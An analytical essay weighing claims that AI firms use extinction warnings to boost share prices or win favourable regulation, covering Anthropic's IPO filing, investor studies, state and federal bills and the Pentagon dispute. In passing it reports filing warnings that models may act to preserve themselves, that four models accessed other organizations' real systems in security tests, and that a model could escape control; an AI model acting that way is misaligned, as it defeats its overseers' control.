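Two days after Coxon's post, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) parodied the risk warnings lawyers would write for people buying shares in Anthropic or OpenAI. Its list calls the collapse of civilization "an acceptable cost" of a noble mission and warns that employees may "scare the hell out of everyone on a random Tuesday". The parody shows that at least some financial journalists saw extinction talk as an embarrassment for the coming share sales. It also gives the output of the entire world economy as the upper figure for the companies' possible market, mocking the kind of promise that leads critics to say AI companies exaggerate their importance.

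Anthropic published its real S-1 on 26 October. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes at length the passage on extinction, which begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers". In it, Anthropic says that sufficiently advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks if people don't develop and operate it with proper safeguards. It adds that such systems might "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", because their goals differ from what people intended or because they try to preserve themselves.

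Most of the section on risk covers more ordinary problems. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that Anthropic has promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing, although its customers can cut their spending fairly quickly. Some contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, and missing certain payments could put the company in default under other agreements. Anthropic has underestimated its computing needs in the past, and if it now overestimates them, it will pay for capacity it doesn't use. It also disclosed that four of its models had gained access to other organizations' real computer systems during security tests, but it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.

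A critic might read some of these admissions as boasts, since an investor who learns that a model broke into a real company's systems may conclude that the model is very capable. Others are hard to mistake for advertising. Anthropic says that people have got around its safeguards before and may do so again. According to Nolan, it also warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic adds that its models do a growing share of its research, including its safety research, and that a misaligned model could undermine that work.

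The section is certainly long. Mills gives word counts for several technology companies' filings:

| Company | Words on risk |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 69,800 |
| Quantinuum | 50,400 |
| Meta | 15,600 |

Anthropic's section is about four and a half times as long as Meta's, but Meta went public in 2012, as Facebook, with a simpler business. Quantinuum is a better comparison because it is also selling shares in a new and expensive technology. It makes quantum computers, which people don't expect to cause human extinction, and its section is still 50,400 words long. So most of the length of Anthropic's section probably has little to do with extinction.

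### Why a legal warning is a poor advertisement

American law requires a company selling shares to describe the important risks of buying them. If the company leaves one out and the shares later fall, investors can sue the company, its directors and the banks that arranged the sale. Listing a remote danger does the company little harm and lets it later tell a court that investors knew about the risk, so lawyers tend to include every risk they can think of.

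Anthropic's chief executive and one of its senior researchers had already warned publicly about extinction, so a prospectus that left out the risk would have been easy to attack in court. A company in that position would have included the warning whether its managers feared extinction, pretended to fear it, or thought the idea ridiculous. The warning is therefore almost no evidence of why Anthropic talks about extinction elsewhere.

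Anthropic's wording of the warning is more informative, because the law left it some choice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats aligning its models as a mostly routine problem. He thinks Anthropic wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding "as much as possible like a normal company", and that it played down the danger "quite a lot". Mills, by contrast, called the filing unusually candid and its risk factors the wildest in the history of such share sales.

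They are using different standards. Anthropic's warning is extreme compared with what other companies tell investors, but mild compared with what its own people say elsewhere. Evan Hubinger's September post about extinction was blunt, while the October prospectus attributed the worry to unnamed people, in a passage that doesn't estimate how likely the danger is. Mowshowitz takes extinction seriously, so he may want a stronger warning than any securities lawyer would write. But his observation counts against the claim that fear of extinction sells shares. If Anthropic believed that, it could have made the fear vivid for prospective buyers, but it used duller language than its staff use on social media.

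Anthropic makes its pitch to investors in the opening of its prospectus, which places AI among "the most consequential technologies in human history". It says that AI could speed up science, raise economic growth and bring cures for major diseases within reach, and that the technology's effects will exceed those of industrialization, electricity, semiconductors and the internet. Anthropic leads with these benefits, but introduces them with the words "If managed well", which leave room for a careful manager. The pitch also uses danger as a reason for customers and governments to prefer Anthropic to its rivals, which is the legitimation claim.

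According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's central plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. That capability is also a step in the argument that AI could cause human extinction. Critics are right that AI companies ask investors to pay for extraordinary power and that the same power makes people afraid, but it doesn't follow that the fear makes investors pay more. A drug company can raise money for a powerful new medicine without wanting investors to dwell on the risk of overdose.

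### The share sale

Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November. It raised about $81 billion by selling 980 million shares at $83 each, according to the Associated Press in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The price rose 17 per cent on the first day, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion.

The first-day rise in Anthropic's shares was ordinary, so it doesn't prove that warning investors about human extinction helped the sale, as a critic might claim. Banks usually price new shares a little low so that they sell easily, and since 1980 new American shares have gained nearly a fifth on average on their first day. The sale shows that a mild, legally required warning of extinction doesn't stop investors from buying. It can't show whether they would have paid more or less without the warning, because there was no otherwise identical sale to compare it with.

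Anthropic's revenue is a simpler explanation. Mowshowitz reports that the company took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45 per cent more than in the previous quarter. If it kept growing at that rate for a year, its revenue would more than quadruple. The $1.75 trillion valuation was about 26 times the company's annual revenue at its third-quarter pace. That is expensive, but investors have often paid high prices for companies that were growing much more slowly. An investor who knew nothing about warnings of AI extinction could have bought the shares on those figures alone.

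Some evidence suggests that investors reacted to the revenue figures. Before the sale, people could bet on Anthropic's value in prediction markets, where traders buy and sell contracts on future events. Mowshowitz considers 45 per cent disappointing by the company's own standards, and blames a period when customers disliked some of its models and OpenAI's improved. These markets implied that Anthropic's value fell by about 4 per cent on the news, and he thinks the fall would have been larger if traders hadn't already known about these problems. In this instance traders were judging Anthropic by its sales and the quality of its products.

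The price then swung widely. Fortune reported that the shares fell below $83 within a week but had risen about 45 per cent from that level, to roughly $120, by 4 December. No estimate of the chance of human extinction changed that much in the same fortnight. Amodei published his second essay on slowing down, with news of the training delay, on 30 November, in the middle of the recovery, but the timing alone does not show that the essay affected the price. Testing for an effect would require subtracting the movements of the market and of other AI companies, which is harder for a new share because there are no months of earlier prices from which to estimate its beta. As Anthropic's trading history grows, economists will be able to study how its share price responds to its executives' statements, which was impossible while the company was private.

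### Do investors price AI risk?

Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, takes a longer view than a single week. Economists say that investors price a risk when shares more exposed to it earn different returns, on average, from shares less exposed to it. Shen looked for this pattern in several steps:

1. From 387,051 Wall Street Journal articles published between 2016 and 2025, Shen selected the 7,787 that contained both a term for AI and a term for risk or uncertainty.
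2. A computer program sorted the words that tend to appear together into 18 topics. Shen read 20 leading articles from each and kept the 14 topics in which at least five articles were really about harm from AI.
3. Shen matched these topics to the seven kinds of risk in a catalogue compiled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Only four kinds matched any topic: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social, economic and environmental harm.
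4. For each kind, Shen calculated how much more or less news appeared each day than the previous day's coverage would predict.
5. Shen then measured how strongly each company's shares responded to these surprises, and whether the most responsive shares earned more in the following month.

Only misinformation had a reliable effect. Shares that tended to rise when news about it surged also earned more later. An investor who bought the fifth of shares that responded most positively to such news, and bet against the fifth that responded least positively, would have earned between 0.49 and 0.57 per cent a month, or about 6 or 7 per cent a year, after adjusting for other known influences on returns.

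The label "misinformation" is a little misleading, because Shen's measure comes from a single topic made up mostly of articles about elections, government policy and AI regulation. It peaks when politicians act, such as when the European Union was passing its AI Act or when the White House issued an executive order. Shen interprets this news as making the rules clearer. Some companies do well when the rules become clear and badly when they are uncertain, so investors want a higher return for holding their shares. If Shen is right, investors were responding more to politics than to false information. Companies that were investing heavily had the greatest exposure, which fits this interpretation because uncertain rules make large investments riskier.

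The evidence is stronger in regressions that follow thousands of shares month by month than in a simpler comparison of the most and least responsive shares. In the regressions, the effect of misinformation news is statistically significant in all 30 versions Shen tried. It also appears in the years before ChatGPT, so the excitement that followed ChatGPT can't fully explain it. In the simpler comparison, only 24 of 75 versions passed even a lenient test of significance, and before the adjustments the difference in returns was too small to distinguish from chance.

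The study does not show how investors respond to warnings of extinction, which is what matters most for the doom-hype critique. The catalogue has a category for the safety and failures of AI systems, which would include a machine out of control, but none of the 14 topics matched it, so Shen never tested whether investors price it. The sample did include articles about extinction. One that Shen uses as an example of obvious AI risk has a headline about a "Godfather of AI" who still worries about human extinction. But the program sorted articles into broad topics, and extinction did not form one of its own. The study is therefore not evidence that investors ignore extinction, or that they reward companies for talking about it.

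A positive result for extinction would also mean that investors demand a higher return for holding a share and so pay less for it today, whereas critics claim that warnings make them pay more. To test that claim, critics need the measurement in Shen's fifth step of whether shares in AI developers rise on days with unexpectedly many articles about extinction. Repeating the study with 2026 prices and a separate count of these articles would test the investment claim much more directly than the September falls can.

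### AI shares as insurance

Investors might also buy AI shares because they fear AI. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models this idea mathematically. Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote the paper's outline and preface, and AI agents wrote most of the rest.

In the model, a household lives partly on wages. Each year there is a small chance, p, of a "singularity", a sudden jump in what AI can do. If one happens, the economy grows by half but the household's share of it halves, leaving the household a quarter poorer. Companies that own AI do extremely well, so anyone worried about losing their income to AI can buy AI shares as insurance, and this demand pushes up the share price. The household can't insure itself fully, because founders and early backers keep many of the most valuable shares.

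Extinction enters as a second probability, ξ (the Greek letter xi), which is the chance that a singularity kills everyone. The price of a share depends on an expression of this form:

(1 − p) + p × (1 − ξ) × m × G

The first part, 1 − p, covers years in which nothing dramatic happens. In the second part, G is how much the company's dividends grow in a singularity, and m is how much more the household values a dollar after becoming poorer. With Chen's numbers, m is about 3.2, and G is 3.2 for AI companies but only 1.2 for the others, so AI companies have an advantage only in the second part. A larger ξ shrinks that part because a household can't collect insurance if it doesn't survive. Extinction adds no third part because no share pays anything if it happens.

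The model gives these prices, expressed as multiples of a company's yearly dividend:

| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that it kills everyone | AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 0.5% | 20% | 13.8 | 10.6 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

In this model, when the yearly chance of a singularity is 1 per cent, raising the chance of extinction from zero to 20 per cent cuts the price of AI shares by 23 per cent and of other shares by 10 per cent. AI shares therefore fall more than others, the reverse of what the investment claim suggests.

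However, a warning may change both probabilities at once. Suppose investors begin with a 0.5 per cent chance of a singularity and no fear of extinction. A persuasive speaker then convinces them that the chance of a singularity is 1 per cent and that it would have a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone. AI shares rise from 15.5 to 20.5 times their dividend, a gain of about a third. They would have risen to 26.5 if the speaker had left out extinction. The critics' view that a frightening message could raise share prices is therefore coherent, but the gain comes from the claim that AI will be powerful enough to take people's incomes. An executive who cared only about the share price would talk about jobs and not mention extinction.

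Chen chose the numbers in the model to illustrate the idea and didn't estimate them from data. He presents the high prices of technology shares as consistent with the model, but high expected profits would explain them too. In his preface, he acknowledges the AI agents' mistakes and one of his own. The model's third proposition, that households may want to block AI development because they can't insure against it, is incorrect as written. The extinction result doesn't depend on that proposition, and readers can check the extinction result from the expression above.

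Asking investors why they bought would be one way to test the insurance idea. Those who most clearly named the danger as a reason, such as Musk and Jaan Tallinn, invested early and hoped to have some influence over what the companies did. People who bought Anthropic shares in November got very little influence because, as Mowshowitz explains, a special class of stock lets the founders largely control the company as long as enough of them stay. Someone frightened of AI could still have bought those shares as protection against losing a job to it, but hardly as a way to prevent extinction.

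## Whether warnings win favourable rules

Some people who want AI built faster also accuse the biggest companies of using extinction warnings for regulatory capture. They mainly fear licences, which large companies can afford but start-ups can't.

### Baptists and bootleggers

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave the best-known version of this argument in June 2023, in an essay called "Why AI Will Save the World". He borrowed a comparison from the economist Bruce Yandle, who had noticed that both Baptists and bootleggers supported American bans on Sunday liquor sales. Baptists thought drinking was wrong, while bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, liked the bans because they closed the legal shops. In Andreessen's essay, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if licences protected them from start-ups and from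 open models, which anyone can download and modify.

The comparison holds even if most of the people giving warnings are honest. It also depends on the form of the rule. Bootleggers gain from a ban on selling liquor but would be ruined if everyone stopped drinking. Similarly, an AI company might profit from a licensing requirement but have good reason to fear a ban on superintelligence.

Yann LeCun, then at Meta, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in October 2023 of trying to capture the industry's regulators. He wrote that "a small number of companies will control AI" if the fear campaigns succeed. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, lists several motives for raising alarm in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*. He says companies that train large models have pushed governments to burden their competitors, including developers of open models, and some entrepreneurs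 have used the danger to interest investors. In his account, legislators can present themselves as saviours, and anyone planning to sell compliance services gains customers. Ng adds that people who receive attention for a mild warning tend to give a stronger one next time, and then feel bound to stay consistent with it.

Ng also says that an individual's motives are hard to guess, so he usually argues about what a policy would do. But David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

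These four men had interests of their own. Andreessen, Ng and Sacks have all invested in start-ups, and Meta was giving away its Llama models when LeCun wrote. Their interests don't refute the argument, but they are a reason to check it against what companies have asked for and what governments have done.

### What OpenAI asked for

On 16 May 2023 Altman asked a US Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license AI models above a certain level of capability and could withdraw the licence. Andreessen would soon warn about almost exactly such a proposal. Altman also wanted safety standards and independent audits, but he told the senators that the rules should not hold back smaller companies, researchers or open models.

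Altman left extinction out of this testimony, so he wasn't using it to argue for licences. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read out Altman's 2015 warning but then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. Congress never created the licensing agency.

Documents that Time magazine obtained in 2023 show that OpenAI had privately lobbied European officials in 2022 for lighter rules in the AI Act. Officials were considering whether to treat general-purpose systems as "high risk", a label that brings strict duties. OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 put separate, lighter duties on the makers of such models.

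OpenAI could honestly hold both positions if it thought GPT-3 was harmless but some later model would not be. The two positions also match the critics' prediction that companies will ask for rules on future systems while protecting the products they already sell. But OpenAI sent its paper to the European officials in September 2022, before the release of ChatGPT and the extinction statement, so it can't have won the concession by frightening them.

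Altman later dropped his request for licences. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for America's lead. By November 2026 he had changed his position again. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that he and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with each company proving that its safeguards work before crossing the next threshold.

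### California's two bills

A company's response to a bill is better evidence than its answer to a senator's question, because the bill might become law. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, was the first serious American attempt to put binding safety duties on developers of the largest models. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them if a model caused mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage.

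OpenAI and Google opposed this bill, though they should have supported it if large developers wanted costly rules to shut out rivals. OpenAI argued that Congress, not California, should regulate the risk. Meta opposed the bill too, partly because it might have made a developer responsible for what other people did with an open model. Anthropic asked for changes, including removing the state's power to sue before any harm had happened. After the legislature made many of them, Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs. Elon Musk, who owned a rival AI company, supported the bill.

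Ng and LeCun campaigned against SB 1047, although hardly any start-up would have spent enough for it to apply. They reasonably worried that the bill would hurt start-ups indirectly. Those that build on Llama depend on Meta continuing to give it away, and Meta might have stopped if it became liable for every modified copy. Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it covered only the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

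California passed a milder law, SB 53, a year later. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who report dangers. The strictest requirements apply to companies with revenue above $500 million a year, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. OpenAI urged Newsom to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead, Meta lobbied against the bill, and trade associations that include Google opposed it.

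New York and Illinois have followed California. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the three states' laws cover transparency, safety plans and incident reporting. None requires developers to get a licence. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects the way California applies SB 53 to affect regulation elsewhere in the US and abroad.

The AI industry got a lighter law in California than the bill it fought in 2024. It did so by arguing that the danger was speculative and that rules would drive companies away. Most of the people warning of extinction opposed the industry in this fight.

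### Political spending

The same split appears in election spending. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state laws on AI, raised $125 million in 2025. Andreessen's firm and Brockman, OpenAI's president, were among its largest donors. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the state's AI safety law. Meta had set aside $65 million for its own political groups by February 2026. That month Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

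| Source of the money | Sum | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future's donors | $125 million | A light national framework in place of state laws |
| Meta | $65 million | State candidates friendly to the AI industry |
| Anthropic | $20 million | Candidates who favour AI safeguards |

On these figures, the groups that wanted lighter rules had more than nine times as much money as Anthropic gave to the other side. Even if Anthropic was funding a push for rules that suited it, as Sacks could argue, its strategy would be unusual, and most of the industry's political money would still be going to its opponents. Brockman's gift complicates any simple account of OpenAI, because its president was helping to fund opposition to state safety laws about a year before he co-wrote the proposal for shared limits.

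### Three versions of Anthropic's federal law

Anthropic is the best remaining candidate for a bootlegger, because it warns of extinction and supports regulation. In 2026 it published proposals in June, circulated a confidential draft bill in the autumn and published more proposals in November.

In his June essay, Amodei called for mandatory tests for risks including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports. The accompanying plan would fine offenders a share of their worldwide revenue, according to Quartz (2026), and keep state laws in force unless Congress passed a law at least as strict.

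Politico obtained the draft bill and published it on 16 October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

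*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft might have made it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft didn't require it to consider the harm of allowing the model. Evaluators could certify themselves, so they might compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audit. The bill would also override the California, New York and Illinois laws and stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The department could not raise the standards itself, so any stronger rule would need another act of Congress.

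Hashim compares Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. The bill would override similar state laws but set standards for evaluators. He thinks Anthropic's draft is worse overall, though better on companies' security and on AI that does AI research.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended the draft in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). He said congressional offices had asked what the June proposals would look like as a bill, and the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted. Hashim reports that Cimino also called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Mowshowitz replied that a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for, so Anthropic must have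 been willing to accept these terms.

Amodei's November essay is much stricter than the draft.

| | June proposals | Draft bill leaked in October | November essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | Stay unless federal law is at least as strict | Federal law overrides those on frontier AI | States may go further in most areas |
| Blocking a model | Government can block dangerous models | Commerce Department must win a court order | Government can block training, internal use or release |
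| Outside checks | Mandatory testing | Registered evaluators, whom developers may pay | Tests by government or licensed organizations, plus evaluators inside the company |

The draft is the best evidence that Anthropic asks for less in private than in public. It fits the version of the regulation claim in which companies talk about disaster and then help to write lenient laws. It doesn't fit the bootlegger story well, because a bootlegger would have asked for expensive licences, and Anthropic asked for weak evaluators and a government that would struggle to block anything. The draft may also reflect Anthropic's guess about what Congress would pass. The November essay appeared about six weeks after the leak, when the company needed to repair its reputation with people who care about safety.

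OpenAI's federal plan, published eight days before Anthropic's in June, has a similar weakness. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the plan describes its override of state laws in much more detail than the tests, thresholds and assessors it depends on.

### Who would pay for the rules?

Sacks called the November plan regulatory capture. He argued that its requirements are fixed costs, which big laboratories can afford, and that the plan "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses use.

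A fixed compliance cost does take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If an audit cost every company $20 million a year, it would take 0.03 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, which was running at about $67 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. It would take 4 per cent from a company with revenue of $500 million, and a start-up with $10 million couldn't pay for it at all.

But a legal threshold can exempt start-ups. California's law has one, and the November essay applies its rules to frontier models and the companies that build them. According to Lawfare, Amodei has repeatedly said that regulation should spare smaller companies that aren't at the frontier. With such an exemption, Sacks's objection would apply mainly to mid-sized companies just above the threshold and to start-ups that hope to reach it. The exemption does reduce safety because, as VandeHei and Allen point out,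 small models that people can download and customize may have few safeguards. But extending the rules to those models would make Sacks's charge much more accurate.

Some of the proposals would cost the largest companies most.

| Proposed rule | Who would bear most of the cost |
|---|---|
| Risk assessments and outside tests | All frontier developers, and the smallest of them most as a share of revenue |
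| Evaluators inside the company | Frontier developers with valuable secrets |
| Government power to block a model | The company about to train, use or release it, and its customers |
| A wait before a new model helps to build the next | The leading developer, if weaker rivals are exempt |
| Liability for harm | Any company that fails to take reasonable care |

Amodei suggests that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. Assuming the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. It would delay the full automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months, by the same estimate.

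Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals when it asked for a slowdown. If every developer had to wait equally long, Anthropic would stay ahead and keep selling the best model, but if only the most advanced models triggered the wait, rivals could catch up while Anthropic paused. Which models the final wording covers therefore matters to anyone who suspects Amodei of protecting his lead.

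In September, Sacks said that product liability should discipline AI companies, rather than a system of government approval (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). An advantage of liability is that a harmless start-up pays little. It works badly for the largest disasters, because a company can't lose more than it owns, and nobody could sue after human extinction. Amodei wants both liability and government approval. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, he says that obeying the new rules should not protect a company from being sued, which a company would be unlikely to request if it wanted a licence to shield it from lawsuits.

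### The White House accord

The measures the companies got were voluntary. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes the response in Washington to Amodei's September call for a slowdown as "political intransigence". In *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), Sacks told CBS News that the fear was "becoming a panic".

On 29 September the leading companies signed an accord at the White House, agreeing to police themselves. Amodei says the accord recommends steps similar to his own proposal for evaluators inside each company. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws or real enforcement.

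Critics can fairly point to the accord, because the companies described a terrible danger and the government let them manage it themselves. But it is hard to credit the warnings with this result, because the administration was already reluctant to regulate and some of the companies were asking for more regulation. Meta and Nvidia got the same lenient terms without having warned of extinction.

Other people used the warnings to demand tougher rules. On 16 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to the Senate that advanced AI posed "plausibly existential risks to humanity". They opposed self-regulation and asked the government to set binding standards and not to weaken strong state laws. Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and Public Citizen, which work mostly on ordinary consumer harms, signed alongside the Future of Life Institute, which has warned of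 extinction.

By October, lawmakers and White House officials saw the current AI leaders as "a monumental political liability", according to *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026).

### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's most serious conflict with the government began over a contract, though it is sometimes mistaken for a punishment for the company's warnings. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic signed a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon in July 2025. The agreement did not allow the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

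Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) bases its timeline of the dispute on the court's opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept similar wording, and Anthropic refused two days later. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. The department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

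The government had used two separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended one designation and Trump's order that all federal agencies stop using Anthropic's technology. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude" (Michigan Public, *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban*, 2026). In August she struck down the designation as a violation of Anthropic's constitutional rights (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). She called it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026).

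The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one, applying a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude so that it wouldn't perform tasks the contract allowed. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

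None of these events concerned extinction. Lin found retaliation against Anthropic for criticizing the Pentagon's views on how to use AI. The dispute shows that Anthropic would give up government business to keep limits on its product, but the $200 million contract was worth only about 0.3 per cent of a year's revenue at the company's autumn rate. The ban on using Claude for defence contracts may cost it more.

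Hashim thinks the experience explains the leaked bill, which reads to him like the work of a company targeted by "a capricious executive branch". Such a company might sincerely want AI regulated and still want a judge to check the government's power over it. June's temporary export controls on the company's models would have given it another reason to want that check.

### A lawsuit and proposed bans

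The warnings have created a more direct legal problem. Claims Journal reported that on 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to use California's laws against unfair business practices to stop the companies from developing more advanced models. Their complaint cites company leaders' statements that the technology could threaten humanity.

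American courts generally let plaintiffs use a defendant's statements against it. Cigarette makers denied the danger of smoking partly for this reason, whereas AI executives have warned about the dangers of AI since at least 2015. The suit may fail, since it asks a judge to halt an industry under a law written to prevent dishonest or unfair trading. Even if it does, the companies will have paid lawyers to argue that their chief executives' warnings don't justify stopping their work.

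Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to Reason magazine, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain traits that might lead to it, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law, and Casar has since said he will prioritise a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

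A company seeking a licence would have no more reason to campaign for either ban than a bootlegger would have to campaign against drinking. Anthropic's plan depends on AI improving AI. Amodei wants to limit the speed of that process and keep people involved in it, but he calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Neither ban is likely to pass soon.

### Has any law matched the prediction?

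The closest match is the EU AI Act, which presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks and report incidents. The act exempts open models from some duties only if they fall below this threshold, which is close to what LeCun feared. Meta refused to sign the voluntary code that explains how to comply, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it.

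That law still differs from the one Andreessen described. It doesn't require a licence, most start-ups fall below the threshold, and OpenAI had lobbied for a lighter version. The European Commission proposed the act in 2021, two years before the extinction statement, but the rules for the largest models came later, and fear of catastrophe may have helped to shape them.

In the United States, the companies that fought binding rules are the clearest winners so far. Google, Meta and OpenAI avoided SB 1047 and now face state laws that mainly require them to publish plans and report accidents. Start-ups and developers of open models have escaped the licences they feared. Anthropic got a state law it supported and a place at the White House, but it lost defence work and is a defendant in the nonprofits' lawsuit.

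Ng and Sacks could still be right about a future law. Congress is working on a federal framework, and the kind of licensed testing Amodei proposes could shut out competitors if legislators set the threshold low or charge every developer the same fee. It could also hurt open models if it requires developers to be able to withdraw a model after release, because they can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

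## What warnings do to the people who hear them

Experiments can test two of the critics' claims about how warnings affect people. Researchers give some people a warning and others a different text, then compare their answers to questions. Critics claim that warnings distract from the harm AI already does, which would mean that people who have just read about extinction care less about that harm. They also claim that fear helps sell AI, which would mean that the warning leaves people more impressed by AI and more willing to use it or pay for it.

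### Three experiments on distraction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the largest test of the distraction claim, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The two political scientists recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Their first study, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants in the United States. The second, in May, had 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain, and the third, in June, had 4,800 in the United States.

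In each study, three groups read five headlines with a few lines of text under each. One group's headlines were about AI as a threat to human existence, another's were about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, and the third's were about AI's benefits. A fourth group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups would see different content in the same tone. In the first study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second, they rated how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter if they happened. In the third, they rated all three.

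The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 points in the third. Their effects on ratings of present harms were less consistent.

| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
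| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it upwards because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four would probably pass the usual 5 per cent test by luck. Six of the seven effects point towards more concern about present harms, the opposite of distraction, but only one is clearly more than chance.

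The seventh effect is the best evidence for the critics. In the second study, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less, though the result narrowly missed statistical significance at the 5 per cent level. The third study didn't reproduce it. Its figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so the headlines are unlikely to have lowered those ratings by more than 0.2 points. But half the participants in the second study were British and each person was asked about one present harm, whereas those in the third were all American and were asked about several, so a small effect in Britain, or on particular harms, is still possible.

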